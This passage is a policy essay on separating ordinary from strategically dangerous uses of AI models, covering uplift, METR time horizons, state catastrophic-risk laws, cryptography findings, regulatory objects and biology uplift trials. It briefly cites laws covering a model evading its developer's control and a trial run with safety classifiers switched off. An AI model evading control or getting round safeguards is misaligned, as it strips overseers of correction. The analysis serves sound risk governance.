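# Telling ordinary from strategically dangerous uses of AI models as capabilities rise gradually

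## Why no natural line separates ordinary from dangerous use

The abilities that make a large AI model useful for programming or chemistry also make it useful to someone who wants to break into computers or produce a pathogen. Companies that sell access to models, and governments that oversee those companies, therefore have to decide which uses to allow and which to restrict. Governments worry most about strategically dangerous uses, which give someone the means to cause mass harm or to shift power between states or within one. These are hard to separate from ordinary uses because the same request to the same model can serve either, and because models improve in small steps, so no particular release marks the point where danger begins.

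Three users could send identically worded requests to a model that can find security flaws in computer code, each asking for any flaw an attacker could exploit. A student submits a two-hundred-line homework program. A hospital's security team submits the code behind its patient records and gives the model access to a test copy of the hospital's network. An intelligence service runs the model against thousands of systems in a foreign country, including some in ministries and power companies. The hospital and a foreign ministry may well run the same commercial software, so the model could even find the same flaw for both the security team, which repairs it, and the intelligence service, which uses it to break in.

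### The user, the field, the tools and the scale

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of the ways in which AI could bring about a catastrophe, expresses a person's capability with AI assistance as

$$C_{\text{user,eff}} = f(C_{\text{user}},\ C_{\text{AI}},\ X)$$

where $C_{\text{user}}$ is what the person can do unaided, $C_{\text{AI}}$ is the capability of the model, and $X$ is the outside access that the assisted work can draw on. The formula is only schematic and gives no way to calculate $f$. It does make plain that the model is one input among several, so a test of the model alone cannot settle what a given person will be able to do with it. In the example, four things vary while the model stays the same.

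One is the user. Uplift is how much better a person does at a task with the model than with other available means. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) defines harmful uplift as the advantage that a determined user gains over using search engines, open documents and ordinary software. Researchers can measure it by giving some people the model and others only those alternatives. The student probably gets a great deal of uplift, whereas the intelligence service already employs people who find such flaws for a living. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) collected expert judgments on how far AI would help competent attackers gain a first foothold in a system. The experts saw the attackers' high baseline of 60% as a key limit on any improvement. They agreed that a model with expert-level skills would bring real benefits, but disagreed about how large those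 would be. The user who gains the most uplift can therefore be different from the most dangerous one. The intelligence service may gain little on any single system and is still the user to worry about, while the student may gain the most and threatens nobody.

How dangerous a use is depends partly on its field. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, starts from the observation that AI capabilities differ greatly between types of task. A model that is excellent with code may be much weaker at laboratory work. Fields also differ in how visible bad intent is. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) notes that the materials and technology for biological weapons often overlap with those for ordinary research, which makes misuse hard to tell from useful work. It adds that experts in a neighbouring field may use AI to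 fill gaps in their own knowledge, so the risk depends on the user and the field together.

A model's tools also change what it can do. In a chat window, the model returns text. If it can also run code, it can test whether a flaw is exploitable, and with a connection to the target it can exploit the flaw. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) examines 177,000 tools built for AI agents, which are models that carry out many-step tasks by operating software. It lists several changes that widen what an agent can do, including moving from tools that only observe to tools that act, and from constrained environments to open ones. It also notes that attackers used general-purpose code-running tools for cyber espionage in 2025. That is the nearest documented match to the intelligence service in the example. But banning such tools would not separate the users, because the hospital's team needs them too.

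Scale is the easiest of the four to overlook. If a skilled analyst needs two working days to check one system, checking five thousand would take one person about forty years. Many copies of a model running side by side could finish far sooner. A good analyst could do any one of these checks, and a reviewer who looked at only one might see nothing that the hospital does not also do. The difference shows only in the pattern of use, meaning what a user or group does over many requests, accounts and days.

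### Capability rises in small steps

If models had leapt at some point from harmless to dangerous, a regulator could simply have drawn the line at the leap. The best-known measurements of progress show something more gradual. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the organisation makes them. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt a large set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. It runs each model on the same tasks, six times per task, and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time a person needs. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is one half. With $t$ for the human time, $h$ for the horizon and $b$ for the steepness of the curve,

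$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{b}}$$

which equals one half when $t = h$. A twelve-hour horizon does not mean that the model works unattended for twelve hours. It describes the difficulty of the task, and models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

The curve has no kink at $h$, so even the headline number depends on where someone puts a cut-off on a smooth curve. With $b = 1$, a model with a 12-hour horizon succeeds at a 24-hour task one time in three, and a model with a 24-hour horizon succeeds half the time. METR chose the 50% threshold, and it also reports horizons at 80%. An attacker who can keep retrying might be content with 5%, while a hospital that relied on the model to declare its systems safe would want something close to 100%.

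*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November, reports that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks with checkable answers. METR had earlier found that the horizon doubled every seven months from 2019, possibly speeding up to every four months in 2024.

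Even when the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, each new model can be too small an improvement to trigger a review. If a developer released a slightly better model each month, each would have a horizon about 21% longer than the last ($2^{1/3.6} \approx 1.21$). After a year the horizon would be ten times as long ($2^{12/3.6} \approx 10$). This matters for marginal risk, the risk a model adds relative to a stated baseline. Suppose a regulator took the models already on the market as the baseline and reviewed a new one only if its horizon was at least 50% longer than theirs. The regulator would review nothing that year, despite the tenfold increase. A fixed baseline, such as the models available on a particular date, would capture the cumulative increase. But the regulator would still have to decide how far above the baseline is too far, and would have no better reason to choose 27 hours than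 25 or 30.

Some evidence suggests that AI progress comes in jumps. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that METR's time-horizon estimate rose from about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 to about twelve for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released only two and a half months later. But the 95% confidence interval for the newer model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the increase could have been almost nothing or more than tenfold. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that multiplying the horizon by a given factor does not represent an equal step in difficulty at every length. Tasks that take people anywhere from two to thirty minutes are about equally hard for the models, so going from three minutes to thirty is much easier than going from thirty minutes to five hours. The essay *general capability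 and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that a benchmark can rank models, but that a small step in the score might be a huge step in real capability or hardly any step at all.

Success on a particular task can also come abruptly. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that an agent built on GPT-5, with a time horizon of around two hours and seventeen minutes, always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. A smooth average may therefore hide a sudden change in the one task that a bioweapon or a major cyberattack depends on, which is a good reason to test dangerous tasks directly. These sudden changes don't establish a natural line, because they occur at different points for different tasks, and the point may also differ between users with different tools.

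A cut-off also depends on knowing how capable a model is, which researchers know less precisely than how fast models are improving. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times, as large as the spread between individual people, would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, or a little over four months of progress at the current pace.

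### A vague boundary with clear cases on each side

Philosophers know this kind of trouble from the ancient puzzle of the heap. Taking one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it being a heap, yet anyone who keeps going ends up with a single grain. Applied to AI models, the reasoning runs as follows:

1. A model with a time horizon of one minute cannot help anyone to cause mass harm.
2. If a model with a horizon of some number of minutes cannot help, then neither can a model whose horizon is one minute longer.
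3. Therefore no model, however long its horizon, can help anyone to cause mass harm.

The conclusion cannot be right, because it would hold for any model, including one that could plan and run an attack unaided. Yet premise 2 seems harmless at each step, and applying it only 1,619 times gets from one minute to 27 hours. The argument also fails in reverse, where it starts from a plainly dangerous model and takes away a minute at a time until even a spelling checker counts as dangerous. Developers rely on premise 2 when they defend each release as hardly different from the one before, and so do critics who would restrict every model because nobody can say where safety ends.

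Philosophers still dispute what has gone wrong in the puzzle, but for practical purposes it is enough that a word can lack an exact boundary and still apply clearly in many cases. Nobody can give the height at which a person becomes tall, yet some people clearly are. Likewise, the student's homework is ordinary use, and a covert campaign to get inside another country's power companies is strategically dangerous. Other cases are hard to classify. A freelance researcher might, without asking anyone, scan a free program that runs on a hundred thousand machines, find a flaw, and hesitate over whom to tell. Even someone who knew every fact about that researcher might be unsure whether the use was ordinary or dangerous.

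The hospital and the intelligence service pose a different problem. The difference between them is clear, since only the hospital has authority over the systems it tests, but the company that runs the model cannot see this in the request. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, compares talking about the safety of a knife with talking about the safety of a knife on a playground. A sharper definition would help with the freelance researcher, but to tell the hospital from the intelligence service, the company needs to know who is asking and what they are connected to.

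### Thresholds as imperfect proxies

Lawmakers commonly deal with a vague boundary by picking a number. Bommasani and colleagues define a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares some quantity with a set value and applies more scrutiny to whoever exceeds it. In one of their examples, American law treats banks with at least $250 billion in assets as systemically important. The failure of a bank with $249 billion would presumably have consequences too, but the threshold is useful because banks and regulators can both tell which side of it a bank is on.

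They argue that such rules have two weaknesses for AI. First, most risks vary continuously while a threshold is discrete, so very different obligations can apply to two nearly identical models. Second, thresholds are imperfect proxies because they must rest on what people can measure, even where the underlying risk can't be measured. The time horizon is a sound measure, but it can miss much of the danger. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. By that count, scanning five thousand foreign systems is a task of the same length as scanning one, although the number of systems is much of what makes the campaign dangerous.

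Companies that set their own thresholds have run into the same difficulty. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had promised stronger safeguards once its models reached certain capability levels. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company conceded that these levels had turned out "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Some models had clearly come close to a level, but Anthropic could not establish whether they had passed it. In biology, for example, its models now pass most of the tests it can run quickly and easily. Anthropic applied the safeguards as a precaution, but admitted that its uncertainty made a weak case for persuading the rest of the industry to act.

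Critics sometimes treat this imprecision as a reason to have no threshold at all. In 2024, when American rules depended on whether a developer had used more than $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations to train a model, the investor Ben Horowitz asked what would happen if a model of that size was the one needed to cure cancer. ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?* reported his objection alongside a reply from Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned for such rules. Aguirre granted that the thresholds did not capture exactly what their supporters wanted, but called it a poor argument to conclude that nobody should do anything. He was right that the conclusion doesn't follow, but Horowitz's question still needs an answer, because a badly placed line can harm people through what it forbids as well as what it permits.

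A false positive is a harmless use that a rule wrongly flags, and a false negative is a dangerous use that it misses. If the company in the example refused every request to find exploitable flaws, it would deny the intelligence service its model, but it would also leave flaws that the hospital's team would have repaired, and another attacker could find them. If the company granted every request, it would help all three. Moving the line reduces one kind of error and increases the other, and the size of that tradeoff depends heavily on how rare dangerous users are. Better information about users and their tools can improve the tradeoff, but collecting it takes money and reduces privacy, and it will not eliminate the errors. A regulator or a company can usefully ask which imperfect rule does the least damage, counting both the harm it lets through and the legitimate work it stops.

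## Deciding which harms are strategic and what the rule classifies

To find the rule that does the least damage, a regulator has to decide which damage counts. It also has to decide whether the rule classifies models, single requests, users, patterns of use, or the companies that build the models. A mistake in either decision can leave a dangerous use outside the rule even if everyone obeys it.

### Harm counted in casualties and dollars

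California and New York have settled on almost the same definition of harm. California's comes from SB 53, a law of September 2025 about developers of frontier models, the general-purpose models that take the most computation to train. The text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than one billion dollars in damage to property. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

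- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same numbers and list. Neither law counts a fall in share value as damage to property. Without that exclusion, an embarrassing incident at a large listed company could pass the billion-dollar threshold just by lowering its share price. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

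Neither state had a special reason to choose 50. An earlier draft of SB 53 set the figure at more than 100 people, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. The law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that New York's original act also started at 100, and that it prohibited large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of such harm. The amended act removed the prohibition and concentrates on disclosure and reporting. New York therefore widened its definition but reduced the consequences of meeting it. That is a reasonable exchange, because a false positive that could have blocked a release under the old act now creates some paperwork for the developer.

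Deaths and dollars are useful measures because courts and insurers already know how to count them. But the definition also lists qualifying causes, which makes it much narrower than its numerical thresholds alone would be. Suppose the intelligence service from the earlier example uses a model to shut down a power grid, and sixty hospital patients die. If its officers direct the model at each stage, the model has not acted without meaningful human oversight, so the attack seems to fall outside the definition. The definition covers expert-level help with a biological weapon but not with a cyberattack. The single-incident requirement leaves another gap. A thousand break-ins that cost two million dollars each would do two billion dollars of damage, but none would qualify unless a court treated them all as one incident.

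### Gains in power that hurt nobody directly

A use is also strategically dangerous if it shifts power between states or within one, but neither law measures such shifts. An older, less formal list came closer. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) proposed six abilities that should oblige a developer to have strong safeguards in place, and to delay a model if those were not ready. The Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, published the list in December 2024, when only three companies had detailed frameworks of this kind and none had explained how it chose its tripwires.

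Two of the six concern chemical and biological weapons. A model would meet one if it could advise a non-expert on producing and releasing such a weapon, and the other if it could help a moderately resourced state program deploy far more damaging ones. Two more concern computer security: dramatically improving a similar state program's cyber operations, and dramatically speeding up the discovery or exploitation of valuable new vulnerabilities. The remaining two are making professional persuasion much cheaper per vote or mind changed, and automating research on AI.

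Karnofsky also used dollar figures, but much larger ones. A threat qualified if it had a substantial likelihood of causing more than $10 billion in total damage to society, or a nontrivial likelihood of causing more than $100 billion. He counted the damage that would remain after people reacted. If a model were very good at fraud, for example, early cases might lead banks to improve their defences before the losses became enormous, so fraud might not need a tripwire. Neither state's definition accounts for such reactions, but doing so is useful because only some advantages disappear once the victim notices them.

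An intelligence service that can read a rival's diplomatic messages could win a negotiation, or a war, without damaging any property. The two laws count intangible property, so losses from the theft of a company's trade secrets might reach a billion dollars, but a foreign ministry's negotiating position has no market price. Research on AI raises a similar problem. The research itself injures nobody, but a company whose models do most of its research may pull far ahead of every competitor and perhaps of most governments.

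Political control is the harm that the laws come least close to covering. A government could use models to read its citizens' messages and identify whoever is organising a protest. Karnofsky's tripwire for persuasion would not cover this, because surveillance does not involve persuading anyone. Both states exclude the federal government's lawful activity from their definitions, so a surveillance program that Congress had authorised would be exempt whatever it did.

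Legislators may have had good reasons to measure harm only in casualties and dollars. Power has no agreed unit, and an agency that could restrict any use of AI that shifted political power would have a great deal of influence over ordinary election campaigns. A short list of named capabilities is safer than a general clause about power. A capability could belong on the list if it gave its holder a large advantage that opponents could not undo in time. Code-breaking is a strong candidate because a state can record encrypted messages today and read them once it learns how, when it is too late for the senders to choose a better code.

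### The lattice-cryptography results of November 2026

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published mathematical results about lattice cryptography. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reported that unreleased Claude models had produced them. A lattice is a regular grid of points, here in hundreds of dimensions. To read a message without the key, an attacker has to solve a problem about the grid, such as finding the point nearest to a given position. Cryptographers believe this is hard even for a quantum computer, which could break much of the encryption now in use. NIST, the American standards agency, therefore based several of its new standards on lattices. It chose structured lattices, whose internal pattern makes them more efficient but may also give an attacker something to exploit.

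Anthropic had shown the results two weeks earlier to several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of outside experts. The group's statement, CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), describes the main result as a new quantum attack on certain structured lattices. If $n$ is the size of each structured component and $k$ is the number of components, the attack takes roughly

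$$n^{\text{poly}(k)\,\log n}$$

steps, where $\text{poly}(k)$ is some polynomial in $k$. For a fixed $k$ this grows far more slowly than an exponential. A toy version, with every constant set to one, gives an idea of the difference. An attack that needs $2^n$ steps needs $2^{256}$ when $n$ is 256 and $2^{512}$ when $n$ is 512. An attack that needs $n^{\log_2 n}$ steps needs $2^{64}$ and then only $2^{81}$, so doubling $n$ buys the defender very little.

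The attack's constants are so large that, CIRG estimated, it would need far more than $2^{1000}$ quantum operations against even the smallest versions of the two main NIST standards. Older attacks need vastly fewer, and even those are out of reach. The standards also gain strength by raising $k$ while keeping $n$ at 256, so stronger versions do not move toward the parameters where the new attack has its advantage. The group advised everyone to continue moving to the new standards. But it also thought it reasonable to expect improvements to the attack soon, and could not say whether they would eventually make the standards easier to break.

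A finding like this matters strategically before it breaks anything. Governments and companies are adopting these standards to protect their secrets, and they now have less reason to be confident about how long the standards will last. Yet the finding falls outside both the California and New York definitions, because the model did not help with a weapon, attack anyone or escape its developer's control, and nobody was hurt.

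The work would have been difficult to classify in advance. A doctoral student and a codebreaker might both ask a model for a faster algorithm for a lattice problem, and neither could know whether the answer would weaken the standards or support them. Parts of Anthropic's research weakened them, but CIRG treated other parts as meaningful evidence that mainstream systems built on *unstructured* lattices are secure. A rule that blocked the whole subject would have blocked that evidence too.

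Publication complicates the legal position further. Both states exclude information that a model provides if it is already publicly accessible in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. Once Anthropic had posted its papers, another model's explanation of the attack would probably be excluded. This is sensible for the second model, but the important period for the first was before publication, when only Anthropic and a few outside experts had the information.

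A more serious case followed within days. Anthropic (2026) disclosed in a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had independently discovered flaws in certain cryptographic methods that the internet relies on for security. These flaws have nothing to do with the lattice papers and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies told the US government and are withholding their methods. *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that on 2 December the National Security Agency urged operators of national security systems to speed up their move to the new standards immediately, although it and two other agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought forward the same move for their own systems from several years away to the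 first half of 2027. For a time, two companies and one government had knowledge that any intelligence service would want, but a rule based on casualties or dollar losses would not have classified it as strategic.

In response, the companies are strengthening the safeguards on their commercial and internal models so that the models do not help develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. This in effect adds code-breaking to the list of strategic harms, which neither state has done. The safeguards may also obstruct honest cryptographers, who test systems by trying to break them. CIRG wants AI companies to do more of this testing with outside researchers and to share what they tried.

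### Five things a rule can classify

Having named the harm, a regulator still needs something to apply the rule to. Each of the candidates is visible to different people.

| What the rule classifies | What it catches | What it misses | Who can observe it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Abilities that every user would gain, before anyone uses them | Tools added later, weaker models working together, the identity of the user | The developer and any testers it admits; everyone, for an open-weight model |
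| The request | An openly dangerous question, before the model answers it | Purpose, and large projects split into innocent-looking parts | The company running the model; nobody else, if users run it on their own machines |
| The user | Whether someone has the training or authority for the work | Stolen accounts, and trusted people who turn to misuse | A provider that checks identity, with help from employers or licensing bodies |
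| The pattern of use | Scale, repetition and the order of steps | Work spread across several providers, and harm done before a pattern appears | Each provider, for its own service only |
| The company | Security, internal use, and the combined effect of all its models | Small developers, and individual users who misuse a model | Regulators, through accounts, filings and inspections |

The three users who ask a model to find exploitable flaws show why this choice matters. A rule about models treats the student, the hospital and the intelligence service alike. So does a rule about requests based only on wording, because their wording is identical. A check on users could establish that the hospital's team has authority over the hospital's network. A check on patterns of use could show that one customer is examining thousands of systems abroad, though a security firm with thousands of clients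 might look much the same. A rule about companies would not separate the three, but it could require the developer to have a method of doing so and to show that it works.

The last column of the table matters as much as the others. Ideally, the rule would classify the intelligence service's purpose, but nobody outside the service can see it.

### The argument for regulating large developers

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that a law on frontier AI should apply to large developers, with a smaller role for particular models and uses. They start from the difficulty of defining a model. Developers retrain their models, combine them and surround them with other software, so a law that requires a report on each new model must say how much change makes a model new. Counting every small adjustment would make the law unworkable, but counting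 only complete rebuilds would miss important changes. A law about companies can avoid this problem by requiring a developer to report at regular intervals on any major new capability in anything it trains, stores or runs, and to report separately any decision likely to bring a large gain in capability.

Some dangers also come from combining models. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer with two models: a highly capable agent with no secret knowledge of biological weapons, and a much weaker model that has such knowledge. Testing each separately might reveal little to worry about, but the two together could be dangerous. Other risks come from how a company is run. A foreign state might steal a valuable training method that the company failed to protect, or an employee might sabotage the company's safety systems.

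A law that applied only once a developer had found that its model was dangerous would also give the developer a reason not to look for danger. Basing coverage on company size avoids this problem, because the company is covered whatever its tests find. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one.

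They compare AI developers with banks, whose products can become risky overnight if internal procedures fail. American law therefore regulates many financial firms as firms. Regulators can approve drugs one at a time because a drug does not normally become more dangerous through anything its maker does after it leaves the factory. Frontier AI looks more like banking in this respect, because a developer can change a model, its safeguards or the tools around it at any time after release.

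SB 53 already does part of this. Its heavier duties apply to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations and that had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Revenue is a questionable choice because a new company might spend $2 billion on research before it sold anything, and those duties would not apply to it. The sample wording about spending would cover that company.

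A developer could divide its spending among several subsidiaries to stay below the limit. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and banking regulators have long experience of seeing through such arrangements, and that so few companies work at the frontier that the trick would be conspicuous. They admit that they have no very good answer for dangerous capabilities that spread to developers behind the frontier. If many small firms could build a model that helped people make biological weapons, a law about the largest companies would not be enough. This is a serious weakness when capability rises quickly, because an ability that is dangerous when five companies have it is still dangerous when fifty do, and a rule that covers only the biggest spenders would miss the smaller firms among them.

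### The case for regulating uses

Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that regulators should look at what people do with AI. They point out that one general-purpose model can write children's stories, draft legal documents and help to choose which job applicants to interview. These uses raise different concerns and have little in common beyond the model's technical properties, such as its size. A rule for the model as a whole therefore has to rely on those properties, which are easy to measure but are poor indicators of any particular harm. Wang and colleagues call such rules broad in scope but shallow in substance.

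Their alternative is to regulate use cases and their effects, and to look for every point at which someone could prevent the harm. For strategic risks, this is the strongest part of their case. Making a biological weapon, for example, takes materials and equipment as well as advice. Unlike a rule about large developers, suppliers' checks on their customers can stop a dangerous order whichever model helped to write it, including an open-weight model that no developer controls.

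Ball and Ramakrishnan think that rules about uses would be more burdensome than rules about companies, because they apply to many more people. Their main example is HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill that would have required risk plans and impact assessments wherever AI made decisions that materially affected things like jobs or loans. They argue that a business might have needed to write an assessment before advertising a job on social media, because the site's algorithm decides who sees the ad. The example is a good argument against broad definitions, but not against a short list of strategically dangerous uses, which would not affect ordinary businesses in the same way.

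Their other objection is harder to answer. Some dangers arise during training, before there is a user to regulate, and users generally cannot detect or correct faults introduced then. Regulating uses is also difficult when the user is the threat. Breaking into a foreign power company is already illegal there, but the intelligence service does it anyway. A rule about uses will restrain such a user only if someone else, usually the company that runs the model, can see the use and has a duty to stop it. The two approaches therefore depend on each other more than the dispute suggests, since a list of forbidden uses defines what the developer must prevent, and the developer's duty makes it responsible for enforcing the list.

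### Tying access to capability

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, autumn 2026) combines several of these objects. It divides AI systems into three tiers and attaches different conditions to each. Anyone could use systems in the learning tier, even anonymously, and developers could publish their weights. Systems in the exploration tier, which are more capable and serve research and business, would involve registration, identity checks and monitoring that grow stricter as capability rises. Only vetted organisations could use full frontier systems, through services that record their use and can withdraw their access.

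Toh and Jain assign a tier by looking at four things: the system's capability, how independently it acts, how serious the consequences are in its field, and its declared purpose together with its safety record. The highest result decides:

$$T = \max(T_{\text{capability}},\ T_{\text{autonomy}},\ T_{\text{field}},\ T_{\text{usage}})$$

A developer therefore cannot put a frontier model in the learning tier, the lowest, by calling it a tutor, because its capability puts it in the highest tier and capability takes precedence over purpose. Autonomy matters too, so a system that can acquire resources or create further agents moves towards the frontier tier even if its test scores alone would put it lower.

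This would probably make little difference to the student, since a weaker model can check a two-hundred-line program. The hospital could apply for vetted access. The freelance researcher who finds flaws in widely used software would have more trouble getting access, because a scheme that vets organisations has no obvious way to vet someone who works alone. The intelligence service might pose as a legitimate company, or use a model whose weights it had already downloaded, since no access scheme can withdraw those weights.

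The gradual rise in capability also makes it hard to set boundaries between tiers. Toh and Jain describe the top tier as at or near the frontier. If that means near the best current model, a system would drop a tier whenever better ones appeared, even though it could do as much as before. If the boundary stays fixed, more systems will cross it each year, and more ordinary work will need vetted access. Toh and Jain want this boundary to depend mainly on tests of dangerous capabilities, which suggests a fixed one. They would have an independent evaluation body define the tiers, arguing that nobody checks developers who classify themselves and that legislation is slow and coarse.

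### Use inside the developer

Access tiers determine who outside a company may use a model, but the company's own staff have it first. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, expected developers to use the most advanced future systems internally before anyone else had them. The cryptography findings fit that prediction, since they all came from unreleased models. A rule that applies only once a model goes on sale would have come too late for any of them. Amos Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, published by the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, argues that safeguards must also cover risky internal uses of advanced models.

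SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model. The law defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, excluding access mainly for development or evaluation, so a model that stays inside the company never triggers a report. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a developer that keeps a powerful model to itself and uses it to make money on the financial markets. That developer might pose a risk to everyone else who trades, even with no customers for the model.

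The law covers internal use through the duties it places on large developers. They must explain how they manage catastrophic risk from their internal use of their own models, and must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of that risk, normally every three months. New York's act has a similar requirement. These rules regulate companies and apply even when a model hasn't been released, as Ball and Ramakrishnan's argument implies.

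But the summaries cover only catastrophic risk as the two states define it. A developer whose unreleased model had found a way to break a widely used encryption method could omit this from a truthful summary. Legislators could close that gap without banning any research by keeping the confidential reports and requiring them to cover a few named capabilities, including code-breaking and the automation of AI research.

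## Measuring what a model adds for different users and fields

A law can name a dangerous capability, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon, but someone still has to find out whether a model has it. Until recently, a developer could rule out serious risk if experts beat its model on a written test. That no longer works in biology. METR notes that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But a regulator can't tell from a high score what a person could do with the model's help, because the person still has to ask useful questions, notice wrong answers and carry out the work. Researchers use uplift trials to study what people can do with that help.

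### How an uplift trial works

The researchers recruit one kind of participant, such as novices, and set them all the same task. They randomly assign some to use AI models as well as the internet and the rest to use the internet alone. In large enough groups, random assignment spreads talent and motivation about evenly, so any difference too big to be luck is most likely due to the models. If participants chose for themselves, the most determined might all choose the models, and the researchers would then mistake the effect of determination for the effect of the models.

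Let $p_M$ be the share of people who succeed with the models and $p_I$ the share who succeed with the internet alone. Researchers report uplift either as a difference or as a ratio:

$$p_M - p_I \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{p_M}{p_I}$$

The ratio of two success rates and the difference between them can give quite different impressions. A rise from 1% to 4% has a ratio of four, while a rise from 50% to 80% has a ratio of 1.6. But if a thousand people made the attempt, the first rise would add 30 successes and the second would add 300. A regulator who wants to estimate harm therefore needs the difference, or the ratio together with the starting rate.

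The researchers also have to choose a task and decide what counts as success. They cannot ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they pick a harmless task that needs similar skills. The less similar the skills are, the less relevant the result is. Finishing the whole task is the measure closest to the harm a regulator fears, but if hardly anyone finishes, a few lucky people can decide the result. Counting intermediate steps gives more data, but those steps matter less. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), an account of an early pilot with common bacteria, reserves the term "real uplift" for cases where AI enables an unskilled person to perform a complex technical task competently. A model could double someone's chance of success and still not meet this demanding standard.

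### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Active Site, a nonprofit that measures what AI can do in synthetic biology, ran the largest public trial of this kind between June and August 2025, with METR's help. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The 153 participants had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, and 81% were undergraduates. They worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. One group of 77 participants could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 could use the internet with every known AI tool blocked.

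Together, the five tasks resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence, but they used a harmless virus that cannot reproduce by itself. Participants received goals and a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions, so they had to work out which methods and materials to use. They could try each task as often as they liked. An independent statistician randomly assigned participants to the two groups, and two couriers mixed the groups' samples before passing them on, so the scientists assessing them did not know who had used a model.

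The researchers had registered the main outcome in advance as success at all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with models and five without succeeded at all three.

| Task | Models and internet | Internet alone |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
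| Producing the virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The models clearly did not make most novices competent virologists, but it is much harder to tell whether they helped a little. Two more successes in the group with models would have put it ahead, at 7.8%. The ratio of success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut the chance of success to about a quarter or raised it to about 2.6 times what it was without them.

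The results for intermediate steps look more favorable to the models. People who had them got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and successfully grew cells about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model, which estimated a 1.4-fold increase in success on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, when they already knew that few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the registered outcome. It does suggest that a very large effect is unlikely.

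The trial had little statistical power because the work was harder than anyone expected. The researchers had planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the group with models would complete the core tasks. Specialists and skilled forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. At the internet group's actual success rate, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised completion from 6.6% to about 12%. The result therefore doesn't give a regulator proof of no uplift, because such a trial would usually miss a near-doubling in the number of people who could do the work.

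### Biology tasks on a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on problems they could solve at a desk. The researchers came mainly from Scale AI, a company that evaluates models, and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. The eight sets of tasks covered virology, molecular biology and some programming, and participants had up to 13 hours for the longest. The models were from the same generation as those Active Site used, and included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

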